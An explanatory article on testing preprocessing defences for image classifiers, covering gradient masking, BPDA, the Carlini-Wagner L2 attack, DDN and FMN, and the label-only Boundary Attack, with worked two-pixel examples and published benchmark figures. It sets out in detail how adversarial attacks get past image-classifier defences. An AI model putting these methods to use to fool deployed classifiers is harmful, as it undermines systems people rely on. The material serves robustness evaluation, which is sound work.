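# Testing preprocessing defences against adversarial examples with minimal-perturbation and decision-only attacks

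## What is a preprocessing defence, and how is its robustness measured?

A preprocessing defence changes an input before it reaches a machine-learning classifier, to try to remove any adversarial perturbation, a small change that an attacker has computed to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Most research concerns images, which the defence may compress, blur, redraw with a generative model, or simplify by rounding pixel values. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists such "input purification" as one of three main kinds of empirical defence, which are defences supported by experiment rather than proof. The other two are training the model to resist attacks and detecting and rejecting altered inputs.

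Preprocessing is popular partly because the defender can add it without changing the classifier. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), an early proposal to use JPEG compression, argued that it should work because JPEG discards detail that people do not notice, and adversarial perturbations often consist of such detail. Finding out whether such a defence works is harder than adding one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that later work quickly showed the evaluations behind most proposed defences to be incorrect or incomplete.

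### Classifiers, adversarial examples and norms

An image classifier is a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such numbers. The classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that is close to x but receives a wrong label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the label in advance.

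"Close" needs a measure, and two are common:

- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

A perturbation's size in one norm does not determine its size in the other. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so 8/255 is a change of eight levels. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 8/255 has an L∞ norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 12.2. A perturbation that changes a single value by 0.5 has a size of 0.5 in both norms.

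*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how such faint changes can alter a label, starting from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays at ε. With 150,528 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε of one brightness step (1/255), the sum rises by about 5.9. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

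### The preprocessor and the pipeline

Write t for the preprocessor. The system that an attacker faces is then f(t(x)), the pipeline: t transforms the image and f classifies the result. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, use this notation, and they treat the whole pipeline as the victim. The main families of t are these:

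- Rounding of pixel values. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, cut each value to 3 bits, which leaves eight brightness levels.
- JPEG compression. Guo and colleagues used quality level 75 out of 100.
- Blurring and denoising. One elaborate version, total variation minimisation, keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest image consistent with them.
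- Resizing and cropping. Many systems do this with no thought of defence, because most classifiers accept images of only one size.
- Random transformations, where the system draws t afresh for each input. Guo and colleagues averaged the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. They also tried image quilting, which reassembles the picture from small patches of clean images and can choose at random among the closest matches.
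- Generative purification. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, or a learned compression model reconstructs the picture so that it resembles a natural image again.

All of these except some of the random ones map many inputs to the same output. Cropping, for example, removes any changes an attacker makes to the discarded border. The defender hopes that x and x + δ will map to the same output, or to outputs close enough to receive the same label. But the discarded detail can also matter to the classifier. *MissClick* (2026), a study of models that find the right place to click on a screenshot, applied JPEG compression at quality 75 to the inputs of one such model, OS-Atlas. The model's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.20% to 79.25%.

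### Gradient attacks, and how a preprocessor can break them

The standard attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label y. The gradient ∇L gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss:

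x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point within distance ε of the original image, and after each step it moves the image back to the nearest point within that distance. Both are fixed-budget attacks, because the attacker sets ε first and then looks for any misclassified input within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their networks had no preprocessor, and their gradients were useful for finding adversarial examples.

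Rounding pixel values can make gradient-based attacks fail. With eight levels, a pixel value of 0.45 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43, and so does every other value between about 0.36 and 0.5. Within that range the output does not change, so the gradient is zero, and at the edges of the range it is undefined. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so it returns the original image. PGD stays at its random starting point. Yet if the attacker raises the pixel by 0.06, to 0.51, the rounded value jumps to 4/7. The classifier then receives a change of 0.14, more than twice the attacker's change. The attack can therefore fail for lack of a useful gradient even if all the adversarial examples still exist.

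This is gradient masking, in which the defence makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced it to several causes. Non-differentiable operations such as rounding give missing or incorrect gradients. Random transformations give noisy gradients, since a gradient computed for one draw of t may not work for the next. Purifiers that run a network many times can produce gradients that vanish or explode.

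Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of their best defences to non-differentiability and randomness. Athalye and colleagues later examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Of these seven, they broke six completely and one partly. Against non-differentiable preprocessors they used BPDA, which runs the real preprocessor on the forward pass and a smooth substitute on the backward pass.

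They also described warning signs of gradient masking. For example, one-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or attacks without gradients may beat attacks with them. An attack with no limit on perturbation size may fail to reach 100% success, random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or a larger budget may not increase success. Any of these signs is reason to suspect a defence, but a defence that shows none of them may still mask gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

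### Robust accuracy and adversarial distance

Researchers report robustness as robust accuracy or adversarial distance. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly when perturbations up to a stated size ε are allowed. Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack found for a given input, usually reported as a mean or median over a test set. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD naturally yield robust accuracy at one ε. Minimal-perturbation attacks yield distances because they search for the smallest change that alters the label, with no preset limit.

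Distances give more information because readers can use them to calculate the robust accuracy at every perturbation size. The table uses invented L2 distances for five images. Image A has distance 0 because the pipeline misclassifies it before any attack.

| Image | Adversarial distance | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
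| B | 0.4 | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| C | 0.9 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| D | 1.6 | correct | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| E | 3.0 | correct | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
| **Robust accuracy** | | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The bottom row is a sample of the robustness-perturbation curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as

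ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

where d(x) is the adversarial distance of image x. At ε = 0 the curve gives ordinary accuracy. One run of a minimal-perturbation attack on each image is enough to draw all of it. With a fixed-budget attack the evaluator has to repeat the attack at each size, or search for the critical size image by image.

A single point on the curve can mislead. A rival pipeline on which all five images have distance 1.2 would have almost the same mean distance as the pipeline in the table, 1.2 against 1.18. Its robust accuracy would be 100% against 40% at ε = 1, but 0% against 20% at ε = 2, so the choice of ε decides which pipeline looks better. Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of published defences also depends on ε. When they moved ε away from the value used by the public leaderboard RobustBench, 17 defences for the small-image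 dataset CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places in the ranking under the L2 norm.

Comparisons across papers also need care because authors scale the L2 norm differently. Guo and colleagues divide it by the norm of the image, while Athalye and colleagues normalise it by the number of pixels.

### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed one does not

An attack is an imperfect search, so the adversarial distance d(x) it finds is an upper bound on d*(x), the true smallest distance at which the label changes. Anyone can check this bound by submitting the altered image to the real pipeline. A failed attack doesn't show that there is no adversarial example within the budget, because the search may have missed one. Athalye and his co-authors point out that a defender must therefore show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

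A measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one. The evaluator keeps the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, so adding an attack can lower the measured curve but never raise it. Suppose another attack on the five images does worse on every image except D, where it finds a perturbation of size 0.7 instead of 1.6. Adding this attack lowers robust accuracy at ε = 1 from 40% to 20%, even though its average result is poor.

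Experiments cannot establish a lower bound on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. This requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance of the image. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* describes the methods that provide such a bound as often impractical because they require so much computation.

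### What the attacker knows

A distance or robust accuracy also depends on what the evaluator let the attacker know. The usual labels for this are unreliable, so it is safer to state what the attacker has. Guo and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's parameters but is unaware of the defence. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) call that same attacker "black-box" and use "gray-box" for one who knows about the defence and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it.

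In an oblivious attack, the attacker has only the classifier f, so they compute the perturbation against f and submit the perturbed input to f(t(x)). Preprocessing often does well against this kind of attack. *MissClick* reports that JPEG compression and blurring each cut the success rate of the untargeted attack on OS-Atlas from 75.07% to below 21%, but cautions that this does not establish robustness to an attack that takes the preprocessing into account.

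An attacker with access to the whole pipeline can mount a preprocessor-aware attack, which uses knowledge of t. Räber and colleagues mounted one against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with JPEG as the preprocessing defence, and reduced its accuracy to 0.24% at an L∞ size of 8/255. The two experiments differ in task and model, so their figures can't be compared directly. Still, a good result against an oblivious attack is little evidence of robustness to an informed one. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

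The last kind of attacker submits images to the pipeline and sees only the predicted label. Attacks under this restriction are called decision-only attacks, and each submitted image is called a query. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) distinguishes decision-only attacks from score-based attacks, in which the attacker also sees the classifier's scores.

A decision-only attacker may still know, or work out, which preprocessor is in use. Sitawarin and colleagues often needed only a few hundred queries to identify a common one. Decision-only attacks are slow, but they use no gradients from the pipeline, so a preprocessor cannot stop them by masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one for this reason. If it succeeds and an attack with full access to the gradients fails, the second attack probably failed because the gradients were not useful.

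## How does the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack find a small perturbation?

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, or C&W, looks for the smallest L2 change that gives an image a wrong label. It turns this search into a minimisation problem suited to gradient descent, solves it several times with different settings, and keeps the adversarial example closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

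### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

The attacker starts with an image x and a target label j, and has full access to the classifier f. The problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to f(x + δ) = j, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Squaring the norm doesn't change which δ is smallest, and it makes the gradient simpler. The difficulty is the condition on the label. A label either changes or stays the same, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a quantity that falls smoothly as the image approaches the target class. Write Zᵢ for the logit of class i, and x′ for x + δ. The margin term is

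m(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ j, minus Zⱼ(x′), 0)

It is positive while some other class has a higher logit than the target, and zero once the target has caught up. The attack then minimises a sum:

‖δ‖₂² + c · m(x + δ)

The constant c sets the weight of the margin relative to the distance. For a suitable c, this problem has the same solution as the original one.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the margin term on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that most earlier attacks had used. Cross-entropy depends on the classifier's probabilities, which hardly change near the original image if the classifier is confident. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ there and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is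 therefore about a million times too large near the boundary, where it makes the loss outweigh the distance term. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

Using logits also let the attack get past defensive distillation. Distillation made the logits much larger, with an average total size of 482 in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that computers rounded their gradients to zero. This gradient masking stopped attacks that relied on the probabilities.

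For an untargeted attack, the margin term becomes the true label's logit minus the largest other logit. This is faster than targeting each wrong label in turn and keeping the closest result, but Carlini and Wagner warn that it is often less accurate.

### Keeping the pixel values valid

Every pixel value in the perturbed image must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping out-of-range values after each step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. If the clipping is done inside the objective instead, the gradient is zero for any value well past the limit, so gradient descent can't bring that value back into range.

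Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems with a change of variables. The attack adjusts a new variable w for each pixel value and computes the image from it:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 for any w. But x′ changes less in response to w when it is near 0 or 1. By the chain rule, a small change in w changes x′ by 2x′(1 − x′) times as much. This factor is 0.5 when x′ is 0.5 (mid-grey) and about 0.02 when x′ is 0.99.

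The attack uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, to minimise the sum with respect to w. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, gradient descent with or without momentum gave equally good results but took much longer. Any of these methods can settle in a poor local minimum, so the paper also describes restarts from random points near the original image.

Finally, the attack rounds each value to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels. This can undo a very small perturbation. If it does, the attack searches further, changing one value at a time until the label is wrong again.

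### The confidence parameter κ

The full version of the margin term has a parameter κ (kappa), which replaces the zero:

m(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ j, minus Zⱼ(x′), −κ)

The parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the largest other logit. A tie is enough at κ = 0, but κ = 5 requires a lead of 5, which produces a more confident mistake at a greater distance from the original image.

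Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 when they measured distances. They used higher values to make adversarial examples that transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one. An evaluator who wants to measure the adversarial distance should use κ = 0, because any higher value requires more than a change of label. A higher κ can still help an oblivious attack, since a perturbation that changes the label by some margin is harder to undo.

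### The search for c

If c is too small, the attack minimises its loss by staying near the original image without crossing the decision boundary. If c is too large, the first steps move towards the target class with little weight on distance, and the attack may cross the boundary far from the closest point. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations grew.

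They recommend the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. For 70% of images in their tests, the resulting distance was within 5% of what the best c could achieve, and for 98% it was within 30%. No single value suits every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2019) and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Models trained to resist attacks often needed higher values.

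The attack therefore searches for c separately for each image. In the code, Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, starts at c = 0.001 and proceeds as follows:

- Run Adam from the original image with the current c.
- If no step of that run produced an adversarial example, multiply c by 10 and start again.
- Once some c has worked, try the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded, and keep halving the gap in this way.
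- Throughout, store the closest adversarial example from any step of any run.

For example, suppose an image has only two pixel values, a and b, and the true label's logit minus the other label's logit is 3a + 4b − 3. The classifier is right while this score is positive. At the image (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 0.5. It falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4), at a rate of √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. The nearest point on the boundary is therefore 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 away, at (0.44, 0.42).

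If the attack moves a distance r in that direction, the sum it minimises is

r² + c · (0.5 − 5r), as long as r is at most 0.1.

A slightly larger r raises the first term at a rate of 2r and lowers the second at a rate of 5c. These rates are equal at r = 2.5c, so c must be at least 0.04 for the attack to reach the boundary at r = 0.1. With a smaller c, the minimum lies short of the boundary, and more iterations will not help. With a larger c, the attack reaches the boundary and stops there, because the margin term is zero on the other side.

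The table follows the search through nine values of c, assuming that each run reaches its minimum.

| Run | c | Distance moved | Score left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.4875 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.375 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | succeeds |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.0325 | 0.0813 | 0.0938 | fails |
| 6 | 0.0438 | 0.1 | 0 | succeeds |
| 7 | 0.0381 | 0.0953 | 0.0234 | fails |
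| 8 | 0.0409 | 0.1 | 0 | succeeds |
| 9 | 0.0395 | 0.0988 | 0.0059 | fails |

A score of exactly zero is a tie. In practice, Adam's steps move the image back and forth across the boundary, and the code stores the closest image that has crossed it, so the recorded distance is a little above 0.1.

Here the first successful run finds the minimum distance, and later runs don't improve on it, because the boundary is a straight line. A neural network's boundary is curved, so a smaller c may lead the attack to a closer part of it. A larger κ makes the perturbation larger. With κ = 1, the score has to fall to −1, which takes a distance of 1.5 / 5 = 0.3, three times the true minimum.

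### How many iterations?

In the paper's comparison of margin terms, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 iterations each. They noted that most images needed fewer iterations, since Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. Carlini's code defaults to nine values of c with 10,000 iterations each, and can end a run early if the loss has stopped falling. A sample script for the same attack, *test attack*, uses 1,000 iterations per value of c. According to the instructions in *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), each setting can be adjusted to make the attack either stronger or faster.

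Other software departs much further from the paper. Torchattacks, a library of attacks, runs its C&W attack with c = 1 and 50 iterations by default, and leaves out the search over c to save time. Two papers that report results for "the C&W attack" may therefore have used very different amounts of computation, and too little can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### Attacking a pipeline

To attack a pipeline f(t(x)), the evaluator has to decide where the preprocessor t enters the calculation. Two toy preprocessors, applied to the two-pixel image, can show what difference this makes. One blurs the image by replacing both values with their average, and the other rounds each value to the nearest tenth. Neither changes the original image (0.5, 0.5).

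The easiest option is an oblivious attack, which runs C&W on the classifier alone. It searches for the boundary of f, though the boundary of f(t(x)) may be elsewhere, and finds the point (0.44, 0.42). The blur turns this into (0.43, 0.43), where the score is 0.01, so the classifier gets the label right again. However, a perturbation of 0.101 in a slightly different direction would have worked, so the defence has added only 1% to the true distance.

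Rounding turns the same point into (0.4, 0.4), where the score is −0.2, so this time the attack succeeds at a distance of 0.1. But it misses a closer adversarial example, at a distance of 0.071, where both values are just under 0.45 and also round to 0.4. Rounding has made the classifier easier to fool than it was without a defence, and the oblivious attack does not reveal this.

If t is differentiable, as blurring is, the evaluator can treat it as the first layer of the network. The margin term then uses Z(t(x′)) instead of Z(x′). The distance term still compares x′ with x, because the attacker submits x′ and the preprocessor acts afterwards. According to Athalye and colleagues, computing gradients through the combined network is often enough to defeat a smooth preprocessor. In the example, the attack finds the blur's true distance of 0.101 this way. The attack can still miss adversarial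 examples if the gradients vanish or explode in a long preprocessor, or if the search gets stuck in a local minimum.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so the same method never changes the starting image. One remedy is to build a smooth imitation of t and attack that instead, but the resulting adversarial examples may not work on the real pipeline. When Athalye and colleagues tried this against two defences, it was completely ineffective against one and many times less effective than BPDA against the other.

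BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) keeps the real preprocessor on the forward pass and uses a substitute only on the backward pass, to compute gradients. Many preprocessors return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This gives

∇f(t(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = t(x)

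The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to adjust the original image. If the preprocessor resizes the image or moves its contents, the identity function is a poor approximation of it, and the attacker needs a substitute that does roughly what the preprocessor does. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also help when the preprocessor is differentiable but its gradients are unhelpful.

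Any adversarial example that BPDA finds is real, because the forward pass uses the actual t. But the gradients are only approximate, so the attack often needs more iterations and may miss the closest example. The identity function doesn't show where rounding jumps from one level to the next. In the two-pixel example, plain gradient descent with BPDA moves in the direction (−3, −4) until both values have dropped below 0.45. The distance is 0.083, which is shorter than the oblivious attack's 0.1 but longer than the true minimum of 0.071.

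| Method | Distance found against the blur | Distance found against rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | fails | 0.100 |
| Exact gradient of the pipeline | 0.101 | fails |
| BPDA with the identity | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| True minimum | 0.101 | 0.071 |

No method is best in both columns, so running all of them makes sense. If the preprocessor is random, the attack must also average gradients over several draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

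### Faster minimal-perturbation attacks

Most of the computation in C&W goes into the search over c, since every new value requires another long run. Several later attacks and one earlier one do not use c.

DeepFool, the earlier attack, treats the classifier as if it were linear around the current image. It calculates the nearest point on the boundary of that linear model, moves there, and repeats until the label changes. On the two-pixel image it would reach the boundary in one step, because that classifier is linear. On a neural network it usually takes more steps, and it stops at the first adversarial example without trying to bring it closer to the original image.

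DDN (decoupled direction and norm), introduced by Rony and colleagues, handles the direction and size of the perturbation separately. At each iteration it takes a step of fixed length along the gradient of the loss. It then rescales the whole perturbation to a new size, 5% smaller than the last if the current image is already adversarial and 5% larger if not. The image therefore moves back and forth across the boundary while the direction improves. DDN doesn't weigh the loss against distance, so there is no c to find.

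Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The C&W runs used nine values of c, with early stopping and up to 10,000 iterations per value.

| Dataset | Attack | Gradient computations | Mean L2 distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 54,007 | 1.396 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 36,009 | 0.154 | 30 minutes |
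| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 0.150 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | C&W | 21,309 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 0.383 | 10 minutes |

DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images, but running it for 300 iterations removed those failures. On ImageNet, DDN found much smaller perturbations than C&W, so the C&W distances were well above the true minimum even after 35 hours of computation. C&W remained slightly better on MNIST.

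DeepFool was even faster, using about 25 gradient computations on CIFAR-10, but less dependable. Rony and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. With perturbations of up to 0.5 in L2, the model's robust accuracy was 64.7% under DeepFool, 57.1% under C&W and 56.9% under DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation found by any of the three attacks for each image lowered it to 56.1%.

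FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends the idea behind DDN to other norms. It alternates between improving the perturbation within a size limit and adjusting that limit. The Brendel-Bethge attack instead starts from an already misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original image, using gradients to estimate the boundary's direction.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. It scores an attack by how closely its robustness-perturbation curve matches the curve formed from the best result of all the attacks on each image, with 100 for a perfect match. For the L2 norm, DDN came first on both CIFAR-10, where it scored 92.9, and ImageNet. FMN was in the top five on both datasets, while C&W did not reach the top five on either. For the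 L0 norm, which counts how many values have changed, a newer attack called σ-zero led with 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet.

The limit of 2,000 passes puts C&W at a disadvantage. Each iteration takes a forward and a backward pass, so the attack could use up to 180,000 passes at its default settings, and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its search to fit the limit. Their ranking therefore shows which attacks do well with few passes, but it is weak evidence of what C&W can find with many more.

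The benchmark also shows that an attack's results depend heavily on its implementation. Foolbox's implementation of the Brendel-Bethge attack succeeded on only 38.3% of CIFAR-10 images under the L2 norm, although an attack with no limit on perturbation size should reach 100%. On ImageNet, APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its own step size, scored 36.2 with a cross-entropy loss and 95.9 with a loss based on differences between logits. This is consistent with what Carlini and Wagner had found years earlier.

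No single attack scored 100, which is a reason to combine several. Scionis and colleagues grouped minimal-perturbation attacks and divided a fixed number of passes among them. Some attacks got only 100 or 200 passes because further iterations rarely improved their results. With 4,000 passes in total, the L2 group matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defences. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes to test a single perturbation size, while the group produced the whole curve across perturbation sizes.

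Faster attacks let evaluators test more images and run more kinds of attack. But a run long enough for an ordinary classifier may be too short for a pipeline. Seven of the nine models in AttackBench were either undefended or trained on adversarial examples, and neither kind is designed to hide gradients. BPDA's gradients are rougher, so an evaluator who uses DDN or FMN with it should check whether a longer run finds smaller perturbations.

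## How can an attack work from the predicted label alone?

A decision-only attack has no gradient to follow. Near the original image, almost every small change leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which one came closest to altering it. These attacks therefore start from an image that the pipeline already gets wrong, even if it looks nothing like the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The search stays close to the decision boundary, where small changes do alter the label.

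In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which they describe as the first effective attack of this kind for deep networks and natural images. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) trace the idea's main ingredients to work from 1997 onwards on removing hidden watermarks from images, where the attacker could only learn from a detector whether the watermark was still there.

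### The Boundary Attack

In an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise. The attack draws every pixel value at random, and draws again if the classifier happens to give the noise the original image's label. A targeted attack starts from any image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The attack then repeats these steps:

- **Step sideways.** Draw a random direction, scale it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and adjust the result so that this distance stays the same. The image has then moved across the surface of a sphere centred on the original.
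- **Step inwards.** If the label is still wrong, move the image towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance.
- **Keep or reject.** If the label is wrong after both steps, the new image replaces the old one. If the label has reverted, discard the new image and draw another direction.

The sideways step matters because an image on the boundary usually can't move straight towards the original without regaining the right label. The two-pixel classifier used earlier is right while 3a + 4b − 3 is positive. The original image is (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest point on the boundary is 0.1 away. Suppose the attack has reached (0.5, 0.37), at a distance of 0.13, where the score is −0.02. Moving 10% closer straight towards the original raises the score to 0.032, so the right label returns. If the attack first steps sideways to (0.45, 0.38), which is also 0.13 away, the score falls to −0.13.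 It can then move 10% closer, to a distance of 0.117, and keep the wrong label. A sideways step the other way, to (0.55, 0.38), restores the right label, so the attack rejects it.

The attack adjusts the sideways step size δ and the inward step size ε as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. The attack reduces δ when the share is much lower and increases it when the share is near 50% or higher. It adjusts ε the same way, based on how often inward steps succeed. Inward steps succeed less often as the image approaches the closest point it can reach, so ε shrinks, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero. When Brendel and his co-authors ran the attack ten times on one image, it ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar size.

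The attack has a misclassified image at every step, so it can return one whenever the evaluator stops it. A success rate with no limit on distance therefore doesn't measure how well the search went, and stopping a run early gives too large a distance.

### How close the attack gets, and what it costs

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with the gradient attacks FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. They tested the networks from Carlini and Wagner's paper on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and three standard networks on 250 images from ImageNet. C&W ran at its default settings, and FGSM used the smallest step that changed the label. The table gives the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of input values, for untargeted attacks.

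| Attack | MNIST (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (× 10⁻⁶) | ImageNet, VGG-19 (× 10⁻⁷) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (× 10⁻⁷) | ImageNet, Inception-v3 (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| C&W | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The distances in the table are squared, which exaggerates the differences between attacks. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's median squared distance is 64% higher than C&W's, but its median L2 distance is only 28% higher. On ResNet-50, its median L2 distance is about a third lower than C&W's. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, which fits the size of the figures, the Boundary Attack's median L2 distances are about 1.68 on MNIST, 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on ResNet-50.

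An attack that uses only labels thus matched attacks with full access to the network. But the ImageNet result is partly due to C&W being a weak baseline, since DeepFool found smaller perturbations than both C&W and the Boundary Attack on all three ImageNet networks. In targeted attacks, C&W found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack on all three networks tested, and on VGG-19 the Boundary Attack's distance was about 32% larger.

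The Boundary Attack is also far more expensive. Brendel and colleagues counted passes through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 |
| C&W | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

Each forward pass in the bottom row is a query, so attacking 250 images at that rate takes 300 million queries. The attack needs far fewer if the evaluator only wants a perturbation that people would not notice, because most of the queries go into the last reductions in distance. An evaluator who wants to know how robust a pipeline is still needs those queries, because the adversarial distance is the measure of robustness.

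The same paper tests the attack on two models whose workings the attackers could not see. Both came from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One recognised brands and the other celebrities. The attack received only the name that each model returned. For some images it found perturbations about as small as those on ImageNet, but most were far larger, with mean squared changes of 10⁻³ to 10⁻², and some left slightly visible noise.

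### The test on defensive distillation

Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which masks gradients by enlarging the logits. They trained one distilled network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and FGSM failed on both. The Boundary Attack still worked, though distillation raised its median squared distance from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. They called the perturbations "fairly similar" in size and concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

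The increase in L2 distance was slight on MNIST, at 8%, but it is hard to call it slight on CIFAR-10, where the distance grew by about 52%, from roughly 0.13 to 0.20. At a perturbation size of 0.15, the attack would succeed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images for the ordinary network and on fewer than half for the distilled one, which an evaluator comparing two defences would count as a real difference.

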